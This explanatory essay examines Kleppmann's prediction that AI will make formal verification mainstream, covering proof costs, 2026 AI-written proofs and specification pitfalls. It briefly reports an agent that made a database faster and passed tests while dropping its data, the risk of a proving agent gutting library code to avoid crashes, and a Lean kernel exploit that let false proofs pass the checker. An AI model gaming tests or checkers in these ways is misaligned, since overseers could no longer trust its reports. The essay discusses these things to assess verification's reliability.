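# Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI will make formal verification mainstream

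## What did Kleppmann predict, and why?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input that the proof's assumptions cover. Researchers have worked on it for decades and have verified some substantial software, including an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols. Most working programmers have never used it. They rely on tests and code review, and fix bugs they find later.

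The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction*, a short blog post of 8 December, that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, will soon bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He has been an associate professor at the University of Cambridge since 2024, and he wrote a widely read book on databases, *Designing Data-Intensive Applications*. He has also done formal verification himself. *Verifying Strong Eventual Consistency in Distributed Systems* (Gomes, Kleppmann and colleagues, 2017) presented the first machine-checked correctness proofs for three data structures that let several computers change their own copies of shared data and still end up with identical copies. Many published algorithms for this problem had turned out to be wrong, including a few whose machine-checked proofs rested on false assumptions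 about the environment in which the algorithm would run.

### What a proof adds to a set of tests

Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. Before anyone can prove it correct, somebody has to write down what "correct" means, in a formal language that leaves no room for interpretation. That statement is the specification. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, a teaching text, specifies sorting with two clauses, which must hold for every possible input list:

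- The output is in order, so no element is larger than the one after it.
- The output is a permutation of the input. It contains exactly the input's elements, each as many times as before.

In symbols, a function *f* is a sorting algorithm if, for all lists *l*, Permutation(*l*, *f*(*l*)) ∧ Sorted(*f*(*l*)). The permutation clause is easy to forget, but without it a function that always returns an empty list would pass, since an empty list is sorted. The ordering clause rules out a function that returns its input unchanged.

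A programmer who tests the function might give it the digits 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 and check that they come back in order. If they do, the function works for that list. But there are infinitely many other lists, and no finite set of tests can cover them all, as Kleppmann (2019) told a programming conference in London years before his prediction. In *The Coming Need for Formal Specification*, an early response to the prediction, Congdon (2025) compares a passing test to an experiment because it confirms the code only under the conditions that somebody tried.

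A proof uses induction to cover the infinite set of possible lists. Insertion sort sets the first element aside, sorts the rest, and inserts the first element where it belongs. An empty list is trivially sorted. If the function correctly sorts every list of *n* elements, it also correctly sorts every list of *n* + 1. It sorts *n* of them, correctly by assumption, and puts the remaining one in front of the first element that is at least as large. The list stays in order, and no element is lost or duplicated. Starting from the empty list and repeating this step shows that the function is correct for lists of any length.

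A human reader can accept that paragraph in a minute, but a computer needs every step, down to elementary facts about permutations. People supply those steps in a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq, the one in the Princeton text). They write a proof script, a series of commands that lead the software through the proof. The script for the final sorting theorem is a single line, because most of the work went into proving earlier theorems. Its commands split the goal into its two clauses and apply one of those theorems to each.

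According to the Rocq manual, the commands gradually build a complete formal object, called a "proof term", and a small core program, the kernel or proof checker, checks whether that term proves the theorem. The rest of the proof assistant can be large, complicated and even faulty, because the kernel rejects the term that a faulty command produces. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the script, and much of Kleppmann's case depends on this.

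### The old economics

Kleppmann argues that few programmers write proofs, even though proofs are much stronger than tests, because they take so much work. His example is seL4, a microkernel (an operating-system kernel with only the essentials). In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved the kernel's functional correctness, meaning that it computes what its specification says. This is a much stronger property than never crashing. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took 200,000 lines of Isabelle and about 20 person-years. Kleppmann calculates that each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. He adds a "wild guess" that a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

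The seL4 paper breaks the effort down further:

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Writing the abstract specification | 4 person-months |
| Prototype and C implementation | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof tools, automation and libraries | about 9 person-years |
| Proof specific to seL4 | 11 person-years |
| Estimated proof effort for a second, similar kernel | 6 person-years |

So the half-day figure includes a lot of one-off research. The estimate for a second kernel works out to about 0.15 person-days per line, assuming 220 working days a year, which is still nearly three times the effort of designing and writing the code.

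The team's own statistics page, Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, lists only 7,500 of the 8,700 lines as verified, because the proof left out the code that starts the machine. A proof also needs maintenance. When the developers added one feature that touched less than 5% of the code, Klein and colleagues needed about a person-year to repair the proof, or 17% of the original proof effort. Kernel developers can accept that because a kernel changes slowly, but a company that ships a new version of its product every week could not.

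Verification of the C code found 144 bugs, after testing and student projects had found 16. Many were simple mistakes such as typing errors, but could still crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Kleppmann states the resulting trade-off in words: for most systems, bugs cost less than the proofs that would eliminate them. As a rule for when to verify, this becomes:

expected cost of the bugs that a proof would remove > cost of the proof

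He then observes that users bear most of the expected cost of bugs, for example when they lose data or time. Economists call such a cost a negative externality. Let *D* be the expected bug costs that fall on the developer, *U* those that fall on users, and *P* the cost of the proof. Verification is worthwhile for developers and users together when *D* + *U* > *P*, but a developer that counts only its own costs will wait until *D* > *P*. Kleppmann does not think the externality was the main obstacle, since proofs were too expensive even for a developer that paid for every bug. It still matters for his prediction, because unless customers or the law shift some of *U* onto developers, *P* has to fall below *D* before they adopt verification by choice.

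In *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, which Kleppmann links to on the rarity of these methods in industry, Wayne points out that tests, type systems and careful review already remove most bugs at a small fraction of the price of proofs. Only the bugs that survive these checks should count when comparing the cost of bugs with the cost of proofs. Wayne's example of rapid progress is IronFleet, a Microsoft project that used tools more automated than seL4's and produced 5,000 lines of verified code in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day. He concludes that full verification of code is a waste of money for most of the industry.

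The exceptions are fields that already pay heavily for assurance. Klein and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of $10,000 per line for a high level of security certification, which gives weaker assurance than a proof. At that rate, certifying seL4 would have cost $87 million. On a later statistics page, the team puts the rule at $1,000 per line. Even that would have come to $8.7 million, probably more than the cost of the eight person-years the team expected a second kernel and its proof to take.

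### Three premises about AI

Kleppmann argues that AI changes both sides of the inequality. He first predicts that proofs will soon become vastly cheaper, and links to reports of LLMs writing proof scripts as evidence. One of these, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, describes a coding agent that completed many proof steps alone but needed an expert as its "project manager".

In *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, Shefer, Engel and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on short programming exercises in three verification tools: Dafny, which has its own language; Nagini, which works on a subset of Python; and Verus, which works on a subset of Rust. In these tools, a programmer adds conditions and hints to the code, and an automatic solver searches for the proof. The model had five runs at each exercise, with repeated chances to correct its errors, and the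 researchers counted an exercise as solved if any run succeeded. Given the code and the specification, the model supplied the missing proof hints for 86% of the Dafny programs, 66% of the Nagini programs and 45% of the Verus programs. When it was given only an English description and the function's name and types, and had to write the specification, code and proof itself, the rates fell to 29% for Dafny and 15% for both Nagini and Verus.

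In updates to the post, Kleppmann pointed to a larger benchmark, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether LLMs could write verified code from formal specifications. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The paper also reports that LLMs' success rate on pure Dafny verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

None of this was close to verifying a kernel. Kleppmann was openly extrapolating when he wrote that it was "not hard" to imagine the process becoming fully automated within a few years. This was a bolder step than it looks, because the hardest part of a large proof is usually finding the invariants, the properties that hold at the start and that every step of the program preserves. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first and larger stage of the seL4 proof. Kleppmann (2022) called finding the right invariant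 the real challenge in *Verifying distributed systems with Isabelle/HOL*, and wrote that people had to do it by hand. By 2025 he expected machines to do it, and the large AI-written proofs of 2026 tested that expectation.

His next premise, about demand, is that AI-written code needs proof because people would otherwise have to review it. In *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, the newsletter version of the post, Kleppmann explains that someone who generates code with AI and then reads all of it carefully saves little time overall. The developer's condition then becomes *D* + *R* > *P* + *S*, where *R* is the cost of the human review that a proof makes unnecessary and *S* is the cost of writing and checking the specification. A proof could then be worthwhile even where bugs do little damage, because it saves reading time. But *R* counts in full only if the specification captures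 everything a reviewer would have looked for, and reviewers also notice slow or unmaintainable code.

The remaining premise is that proof scripts suit LLMs unusually well. LLMs are prone to "hallucination", or producing plausible nonsense. In an essay or ordinary code, the nonsense may survive until it does damage. In a proof script, the checker rejects it and the model tries again, so a false step wastes only computing time. Kleppmann considers it "virtually impossible" to sneak an invalid proof past the checker. But the checker does not protect against mistakes in the definitions and specifications on which the proof rests, where the Galois author ran into his worst errors.

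### Specifications, compilers and culture

Kleppmann concedes that software will not suddenly be free of bugs. He expects the difficulty to move to writing the specification and checking that the proved properties are the ones people actually cared about. Reading and writing specifications will still take expertise, but he is optimistic because writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand, and because AI agents could help by translating between formal and natural language. Something may get lost in that translation, but he calls this "a manageable risk".

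The seL4 figures support him on speed, since the specification took four person-months and the proof took 20 person-years, 60 times as much work. They support him less on how easy specifications are to read. The abstract specification ran to 4,900 lines of Isabelle, about a third of the size of the C code when both are in the same notation, so someone who trusts the proof and skips the code still has to understand a long technical document. A proof assistant also can't establish that the specification is the right one, which is impossible to prove, according to the Princeton University text. The text defines "sorted" in two different ways and proves that the definitions agree, which raises confidence in them but doesn't prove that they are right.

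In the most ambitious part of the post, Kleppmann compares AI to compilers, which translate source code into machine code that programmers do not read. He hopes that programmers will one day state the properties they want, let an AI write both the program and the proof, and have just as little reason to read the program.

The comparison is imperfect because a compiler starts from source code, which already spells out the computation step by step, while a specification can leave a great deal open. The two sorting clauses, for instance, put no limit on time or memory. A program that tried every arrangement of the list until it found the sorted one would satisfy them, even though it would be far too slow to sort 50 numbers. A person who never looks at the code therefore has to write down many expectations that programmers normally leave unspoken.

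Kleppmann ends by saying he suspects that the limiting factor will soon be culture rather than technology, because programmers will need time to realise that formal methods have become practical. He doesn't say what would count as "mainstream". It could mean that most developers use a proof tool, that most new code comes with a proof, or only that verification becomes normal for a few critical components. His dates are also vague, as he expects full automation of proof writing "in the next few years" and mainstream use "in the foreseeable future".

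### Early reactions

The post quickly found a large audience, and a day later the programmer and blogger Simon Willison endorsed it. Willison (2025), in *Prediction*, wrote that LLM-generated code can benefit enormously from stronger verification, and that LLMs make notoriously difficult verification tools easier to use. He named Dafny, Nagini and Verus as examples, while Kleppmann had listed Rocq, Isabelle, Lean and two similar systems. Willison's examples are arguably easier to imagine in an ordinary programming job, since Nagini works on a subset of Python and Verus on a subset of Rust.

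Congdon agreed that programmers need systematic tools now that the effort of writing code is falling faster than the effort of reviewing it, but he wanted something more modest than Kleppmann did. AI would turn an English description into formal models of the whole system, use them to find the components on which correctness depends, and prove only the most critical of these. An LLM would audit the rest. He worried that too few people understand the formal languages, since a reviewer without that knowledge cannot find the flaws in a specification that an AI has written. He suggested that universities teach the subject to undergraduates.

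The Hacker News discussion *AI will make formal verification go mainstream* (evakhoury, 2025), opened on 16 December, drew 827 points and 434 comments. Unsurprisingly, the chief executive of Harmonic, which builds AI for writing proofs, was enthusiastic. A commenter who reported decades of experience with proof tools disagreed strongly, arguing that specification is hard, creative work that an LLM cannot do for you. Another thought AI would do more good by writing the tedious kinds of test that programmers tend to skip, such as fuzzing, which runs a program on very many automatically generated inputs. This last objection concerns the economics of verification, because AI lowers the cost of tests as well as proofs, and every bug that a better test catches is one fewer for a proof to remove.

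## Can AI now write the proofs cheaply enough for ordinary software?

When Kleppmann made his prediction, the evidence for it came from small jobs under close expert supervision. The Galois author, for instance, had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to formalise a 2009 research paper in Lean. He wrote almost no Lean, and about halfway through his plan he had 2,535 lines, roughly half of them proof, but he thought he would have been quicker by hand. The agent fairly often got stuck and kept trying variations on ideas that had already failed. More rarely, it got a concept wrong and recorded the error in its comments, which led to further mistakes later. Finding such an error required someone who already knew proof assistants well.

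In 2026 researchers tested AI on proofs inside existing projects, where a theorem may depend on definitions and earlier results in many other files. KVerus, a system from May, succeeded on 51.0% of such tasks and verified 23 previously unverified functions in one codebase. In October, *RAIN* (2026) reported that its agent for Rocq proved 95.8% of the theorems in one benchmark and 90.3% in another. The two systems were tested on different benchmarks, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure progress from May to October.

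Somebody still has to state each theorem, and a startup called Theorem has tried to automate that part too. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, software generated a correctness specification for each of 1,276 translations of Rocq code into Lean, and AI found the proofs. The company estimates that the verification alone would have taken people 2.5 person-years. In October 2026 Theorem and Anthropic published the results of applying a similar approach to widely used software.

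### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents machine-checked proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, including data parsers and compression software. The libraries' developers were already taking part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzz-tests open-source software. For these tests, they maintain a harness, a short program that passes each generated string of bytes to the library. Anthropic and Theorem set out to prove that no string can make the harness crash.

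Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the procedure:

1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design that is easier to model mathematically than the chips in most PCs. It also inserts checks that stop the program at an invalid memory access or an undefined operation, so that silent errors become crashes.
2. Theorem's software joins this program to a mathematical model of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem. No person writes any part of it.
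3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and the Rocq kernel accepts or rejects it.

For a compiled program *B*, the theorem is roughly this:

*B* ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion, for every input smaller than 64 MB, every memory layout, and every series of operating-system responses that the model allows.

The 64 MB limit is a setting that anyone can raise, but they then have to regenerate the theorem and find a new proof.

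Sometimes the agent can't finish a proof because a bug in the library makes the theorem false. It then patches the library, and the software generates a new theorem about the patched program for the agent to prove. The agent could exploit this by removing most of what the program does, which is the easiest way to stop it from crashing. The developers therefore penalised patches, gave the agent extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited a log of every change.

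Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses and found hundreds of bugs in the process. Some of the bugs occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the example of a buffer overflow in the library libexpat and says the proofs total about 180 million lines.

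A few results prove more than the absence of crashes. Some harnesses compress data, decompress it and check that the output matches the original, so a proof that such a harness never fails also covers this property. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for that compression format. In another trial, AI generated an interpreter for a subset of Python, with a proof that it follows Python's rules. The developers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and the standard one, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The differences were known edge cases.

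Anthropic and Theorem brought *S*, the cost of the specification in the condition *D* + *R* > *P* + *S*, close to zero by reusing harnesses that developers had written for another purpose. *P*, the cost of the proof, became mainly the cost of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge for their models. That cost is still a problem because a typical proof runs to about 600,000 lines. The finished text alone takes millions of tokens, and the agent uses more on failed attempts and on reading the proof checker's output. Lim and colleagues put lower token costs first among the improvements that would make verification as routine as fuzzing.

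### What the free specification leaves out

Lim and colleagues object that a fuzzing harness makes a poor specification. Its purpose is to feed bytes into the library efficiently, so it usually makes one fixed series of calls. Their example is a small library that can open, read and close a stream of data. Its harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, which never crashes. But the read function checks the requested length against the size of the whole stream instead of the part that is left. A program that twice asks for 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream will therefore read 16 bytes past the end, even though the proof about the harness is valid.

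They examined 29 of the verified libraries and found that the harnesses call on average 22.1% of the functions each library offers to other programs. They then used AI agents to write more general harnesses, which turn their input into any permitted series of calls, and raised the average to 89.3%. They released the new harnesses as open challenges because the corresponding theorems are considerably harder to prove.

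The hard part is finding the invariants, which Kleppmann expected machines to do. The October proofs partly support him. A loop over 64 million bytes is too long to prove one step at a time, so Claude must have found invariants for the loops inside these programs. But each harness starts with a fresh copy of the library and makes a known series of calls. A proof about every possible series needs an invariant that describes every state in which a well-behaved program could leave the library, including its memory and any open files or streams. Finding one for a whole library is closer to what the seL4 team had to do for its kernel.

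### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind applied its AlphaProof Code system to libsignal, the code that implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. This project did require people to approve a specification. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) explain in *AlphaProof Code* that one agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance. After people review and approve it, other agents search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts only proofs that Lean's kernel has checked against the approved version. Five people completed the project in four weeks.

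The proofs cover the handshake with which two users start a conversation and the "ratchet" that keeps changing their keys afterwards. They establish four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an eavesdropper cannot learn the key on which the two users agree.
- **Authentication:** each user shares that key with the intended person and not with an impostor.
- **Forward secrecy:** a thief who obtains the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
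- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the users have exchanged fresh keys.

These properties are much stronger than the absence of crashes, and they depend on what an attacker can do. Some of the proofs are symbolic, meaning they assume perfect cryptography. The attacker may intercept, change and replay messages, but can never decrypt one without the key. Such a proof can rule out mistakes in how the protocol combines its parts, but not a weakness in the encryption method itself. The project also includes computational proofs, in which the attacker may be any reasonably fast algorithm and the conclusion holds as long as certain mathematical problems are too hard for it to solve.

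The agents proved all this about machine code for AArch64, the processor design in most phones. Chaudhuri and colleagues call these the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. But the program the agents verified was small. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that it handles sessions and messages between two people and does not include all of libsignal.

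DeepMind published two figures for the length of the proof on the same day. The announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives over three million lines of Lean, while the technical report gives about 6.5 million. The lower figure may cover only some of the proofs or be an earlier total. The technical report's figure is more useful because it separates the 6.5 million lines that the agents generated from another 26,000 that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the model of the processor.

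So *S* did not disappear here. The trusted part is about five times as long as seL4's abstract specification, although other projects could reuse the processor model. The human effort was still small, at about five person-months (five people working full-time for four weeks), compared with 20 person-years for the seL4 proof.

### Why the proofs grew while the work shrank

One of the libraries in the Anthropic project is cJSON, which reads and writes the common data format JSON. The 391 lines of C in its parser reportedly took 630,000 lines of proof. This looks absurd next to seL4:

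| | seL4 (2009) | cJSON parser (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines | 391 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 630,000 lines of Rocq |
| Proof per line of C | 23 lines | about 1,600 lines |
| Subject of the proof | C source code | a complete compiled program |
| Property | functional correctness | no crash on inputs under 64 MB |
| Author of the proof | people | Claude |

At the seL4 team's pace, 630,000 lines would have taken 63 person-years. But the team had good reason to keep its proof short, since people had to write and maintain every line. An agent can write the same tedious argument a hundred times, and nobody needs to read it once the proof checker has accepted it. The agents also repeat themselves from one proof to the next, and Lim and colleagues say the reuse of proofs about shared code still has to improve.

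Much of the remaining difference comes from what is counted. The 391 lines cover only the parser, while the proof covers every instruction the program can run, including the compiler's extra checks and any standard library code the parser uses. OpenNET gives a typical size of 18,000 RISC-V instructions for a 600,000-line proof, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction, which is not far from seL4's 23 lines per line of C.

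The two proofs also establish different things. A parser that rejected every input would never crash, so it could satisfy the cJSON theorem, but it would fail any sensible specification of a parser. The seL4 proof is much stronger in this respect. However, the original seL4 proof was about source code and assumed that the compiler would translate it correctly, which a proof about the compiled program doesn't need to assume.

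For these reasons, proof lines per line of code is now a poor measure of the labor and money a proof takes. Human hours and token bills are better measures, and the hours have clearly fallen a lot.

### Who uses these tools?

The libraries in the Anthropic project are ordinary software in the sense that many programs depend on similar code. But the people who verified them work for a leading AI laboratory and a company that specialises in verification, and the Signal team works for another leading laboratory. Their results show that experts with the best models can produce the proofs, but an ordinary company with a deadline is in a different position.

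Other recent examples also come from specialists. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published proof covering the whole behaviour of a Linux program on x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. The Anthropic proofs do the same for RISC-V, but few companies run their software on RISC-V, so the x86 proof removes one practical obstacle. It still took expert guidance as well as frontier models.

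*Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes how Category Labs, which builds a blockchain, started to model one of its payment rules in Rocq before anyone had written the code, and found a design mistake within a few weeks. At first the proof covered only the model, but the team later proved that the C++ function behaves the same way. One such proof took four person-weeks in July 2025. That effort can be worthwhile for a system that handles other people's money, where a single bug may be ruinous, but most software teams would find it hard to justify.

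Alperen Keles (2026) nevertheless wrote on 13 November, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, that AI "*has* made formal verification go mainstream", though he doubts that people can easily judge what the proofs are worth. He points to the growing number of verification startups, to the Anthropic project, and to prominent developers of AI coding tools who now talk about formal verification. This is good evidence of interest among people who build such tools, but much weaker evidence about the people who use them, because Keles gives no figures on how many teams verify their code.

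In the summer, Hansen (2026) took a very different view in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*. He wrote that existing verification tools had not noticeably affected the wider culture of software engineering, and that better AI provers alone would not change this. In his view, engineers first have to know that provably correct code is possible, and be comfortable enough with the idea to ask an AI for it. A survey of ordinary teams, or a count of projects that run a proof checker on every change, would be better evidence than either man's impression.

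### Software without a specification

Commenters on Hacker News thought the cultural problem was more fundamental than the slow spread of awareness that Kleppmann expected. One argued that the industry refuses to decide what its software should do. In this view, a company that can't keep its existing tests passing is unlikely to agree on a formal specification and delay a release because the code doesn't meet it.

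Another commenter listed problems that take up a programmer's day but that a proof would not solve, such as confusing interfaces, outside services that change without warning, and customers who don't know what they want. A third, with 20 years of experience, said that most software is itself how people find out what it should do. A specification written at the start for such a program would soon be out of date, however cheaply an AI could prove that the code met it.

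Keles agrees with part of this despite his verdict. He compares a program to a car. Engineers can describe precisely what an engine or a database should do, but no formula defines a good seat or a good user interface. He thinks trying to verify that second kind of software as a whole is hopeless, although one can still prove particular facts about it.

These objections are strongest against Kleppmann's larger hope that programmers will state what they want and never look at the code, and weaker against the kind of proof that Anthropic and Theorem produced. A team can decide that a parser shouldn't crash without consulting a customer. The same goes for other properties that almost every program should have, and a tool could check these without asking the team to write anything down. Many programmers already accept something similar from type systems, which another commenter described as a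 limited form of formal verification that has long been mainstream. Lim and colleagues see OSS-Fuzz as a precedent because it made continuous fuzzing standard practice by asking developers only for a harness.

For properties specific to one program, someone must still find the specification worth writing. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) of the verification firm Runtime Verification see a benefit even before any proof is complete, because a formal model of a program can serve as a reference for fuzzing and other tests. That early benefit may be enough to justify the effort.

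Faster code could be another incentive to verify software. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) discusses lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean with a proof that decompression always returns the original data. An agent can rewrite such a program aggressively to make it faster, and the proof checker will reject any version for which the proof no longer works. Lorica contrasts this with a coding agent whose changes made a database six times faster and passed every test, even though the database no longer stored the data. A proof could have prevented this if someone had specified that the database must keep its users' data.

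## What can still go wrong when the proof has been checked?

Kleppmann hopes that programmers will one day run AI-written code without reading it, as they do with a compiler's output. That is safe only if the theorem captures what people wanted from the program, and if the proof checker and everything else the proof relies on work correctly. Both conditions failed at times in 2026, though weak or mistaken specifications seem much more common than faulty checkers.

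### Specifications that allow too much

The full specification of sorting requires the output to be in order and to be a permutation of the input. Without the permutation clause, only this is left:

Most reviewers would notice a missing clause, but smaller gaps are harder to see. The clause might be there but not specify how many times each element must appear. A function that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would then pass, and if the numbers were payments, one would be lost.

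Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how much the word "verified" can hide. They developed Emergence AI's *VCG*, a system in which seven AI agents plan, specify, write and prove programs in Dafny. Their audit separates three properties:

- **Acceptance:** Dafny accepts the program.
- **Binding:** at least one "ensures" clause, where a Dafny program states what its result must satisfy, refers to a definition in a separate specification file.
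- **Fidelity:** the specification captures what the user asked for.

They first rebuilt another group's system, in which a model writes Dafny code and software translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of short programming exercises, with ten attempts at each.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
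| Dafny accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any ensures clause | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Accepted programs with a clause bound to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

About nine in ten "verified" programs therefore contained no statement of what their result should be. Dafny had proved only more basic facts about them, such as that they always finish. This probably happened because the example in the prompt had test cases in place of a specification. Dafny assumes during the proof that such tests succeed, and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single verification rate, not the system they rebuilt.

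Most of the programs worked, so the figures do not mean that 98% of them were wrong. On HumanEval, 94.2% of those without an ensures clause passed the tests, compared with 80.2% of those with one, perhaps because the models wrote such clauses for harder problems. An ensures clause can also state the right property and still fail the binding check because it doesn't refer to the specification file. But the proofs gave little reason to believe that the programs worked.

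VCG rejects any component that fails the binding check, so Vempaty and colleagues used it to study fidelity, this time with programs translated into Rust. On one benchmark it produced 1,080 fully verified programs, of which 124 (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On another, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. These failures could come from weak specifications or from errors in the translation or the tests.

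Another check tests the specification directly by turning it into a small program and running it on right and wrong answers. On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs had a proof and passed their tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) passed the full set of checks, which includes this one. This is awkward for Kleppmann, who wants people to read the specification instead of the code, because in many of these cases the code seems to have been better.

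These were small exercises in which the AI wrote its own specification from an English description. Anthropic and DeepMind avoided the worst of the problem because the agents that searched for proofs could not choose the theorem. Checking whether a specification accepts wrong answers is also an easy way to test it. A sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order accepts an empty list as the sorted version of 3, 1, 2, so this one wrong answer shows that the specification is incomplete.

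### Specifications that an AI gets wrong

Kleppmann expects AI to help translate between English and formal specifications, and calls the risk of losing meaning in translation manageable. Yang, Li and colleagues tried to measure that risk in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026). They gave six models an English description and a working program for each of 164 exercises, and asked for a specification in Rocq. They tested each specification on correct pairs of input and output, with an average of 756 pairs per exercise. They also made ten incorrect pairs by altering an operator in the correct program and recording a wrong output. A specification passed if an LLM could prove that it accepts every correct pair, but could not prove that it accepts any incorrect one.

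The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed on 28.05% of the exercises (46 of 164), and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, on 1.22% (two). These scores are better evidence that specifications are hard to grade than that AI writes bad ones, because a failed proof doesn't show that the specification is wrong. Experts also wrote and reviewed specifications for all 164 exercises, and even with these, the best model could finish the proofs about correct pairs in only 50 cases (30.49%). A model that wrote perfect specifications might therefore not have scored much above 28%. The models also date from late 2025 or earlier.

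Tolmach and Klaus cite more direct evidence. In one study, an agent got 89.5% of its Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements to compile, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In another, LLM judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications for Verus.

They also give an example from the FaithformBench benchmark. A model had to formalise a deliberately wrong step: if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The model's Lean version made *x* a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^*x* = 5. Since anything follows from an impossible assumption, the false claim became provable.

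To catch this, a reviewer has to notice one symbol and understand its consequences. Few people could do that, as Congdon warned. He quotes Wayne's estimate that all the experts in TLA+, a popular language for modelling systems, would fit into a large school bus. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a similar example in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His two-line Lean statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the statement.

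People who can't read Lean can still supply examples of right and wrong behaviour, and software can test a specification against those examples. "Manageable" seems fair for a team with an expert reviewer or a good set of examples, but too optimistic for a team with neither.

### A bug in the proof checker

Kleppmann also thought it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it.

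A week later, Lean's creator explained the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean users can define one data type inside another, such as a tree that keeps its branches in a list. To handle such a definition, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the definition had a parameter that none of its data fields used, the auxiliary type omitted it and the kernel never checked it. An attacker could supply an invalid expression for that parameter and obtain a proof of "False". Every statement follows from "False", including that a faulty program is correct.

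Lean's normal front end would have caught the invalid expression, so the attack needed a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura does not treat this as an excuse, because the kernel is supposed to reject bad definitions on its own. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. Lean (2026) warned in the release notes that the exploit also worked against comparator, the tool it recommends for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. Six days earlier, Lean had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, but that bug did not affect comparator.

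Many Lean users also run a second, independent checker called nanoda, but a slightly old version of it accepted the disproof too. That version had an unrelated bug, which its developer had only just fixed, and Kumar's proof exploited both that bug and the one in Lean. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used AI to find several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps, as long as people keep it up to date.

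*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean came with four additional kernels by October. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close supervision and proved it consistent, which means that con-leche can't accept a proof of False. But the proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and it relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. A bug in Lean's compiler could also affect con-leche when it runs. The developers also made a Rust version and proved that it follows the same checking algorithm, since the same compiler bug is unlikely to exist in both languages.

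The developer who supervised this work has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Kleppmann's "virtually impossible" was too strong in July, but it is reasonable for a Lean proof that has passed all the current kernels. But someone has to run those kernels, and de Moura says the present method does not scale to the largest AI-written proofs. Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries are in Rocq, so the new kernels don't help with them.

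### Four questions to ask about a checked proof

Buzzard recommends four questions for anyone who hears that an AI-written proof "is checked in Lean":

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof use only the standard axioms?
4. Does a second kernel accept it?

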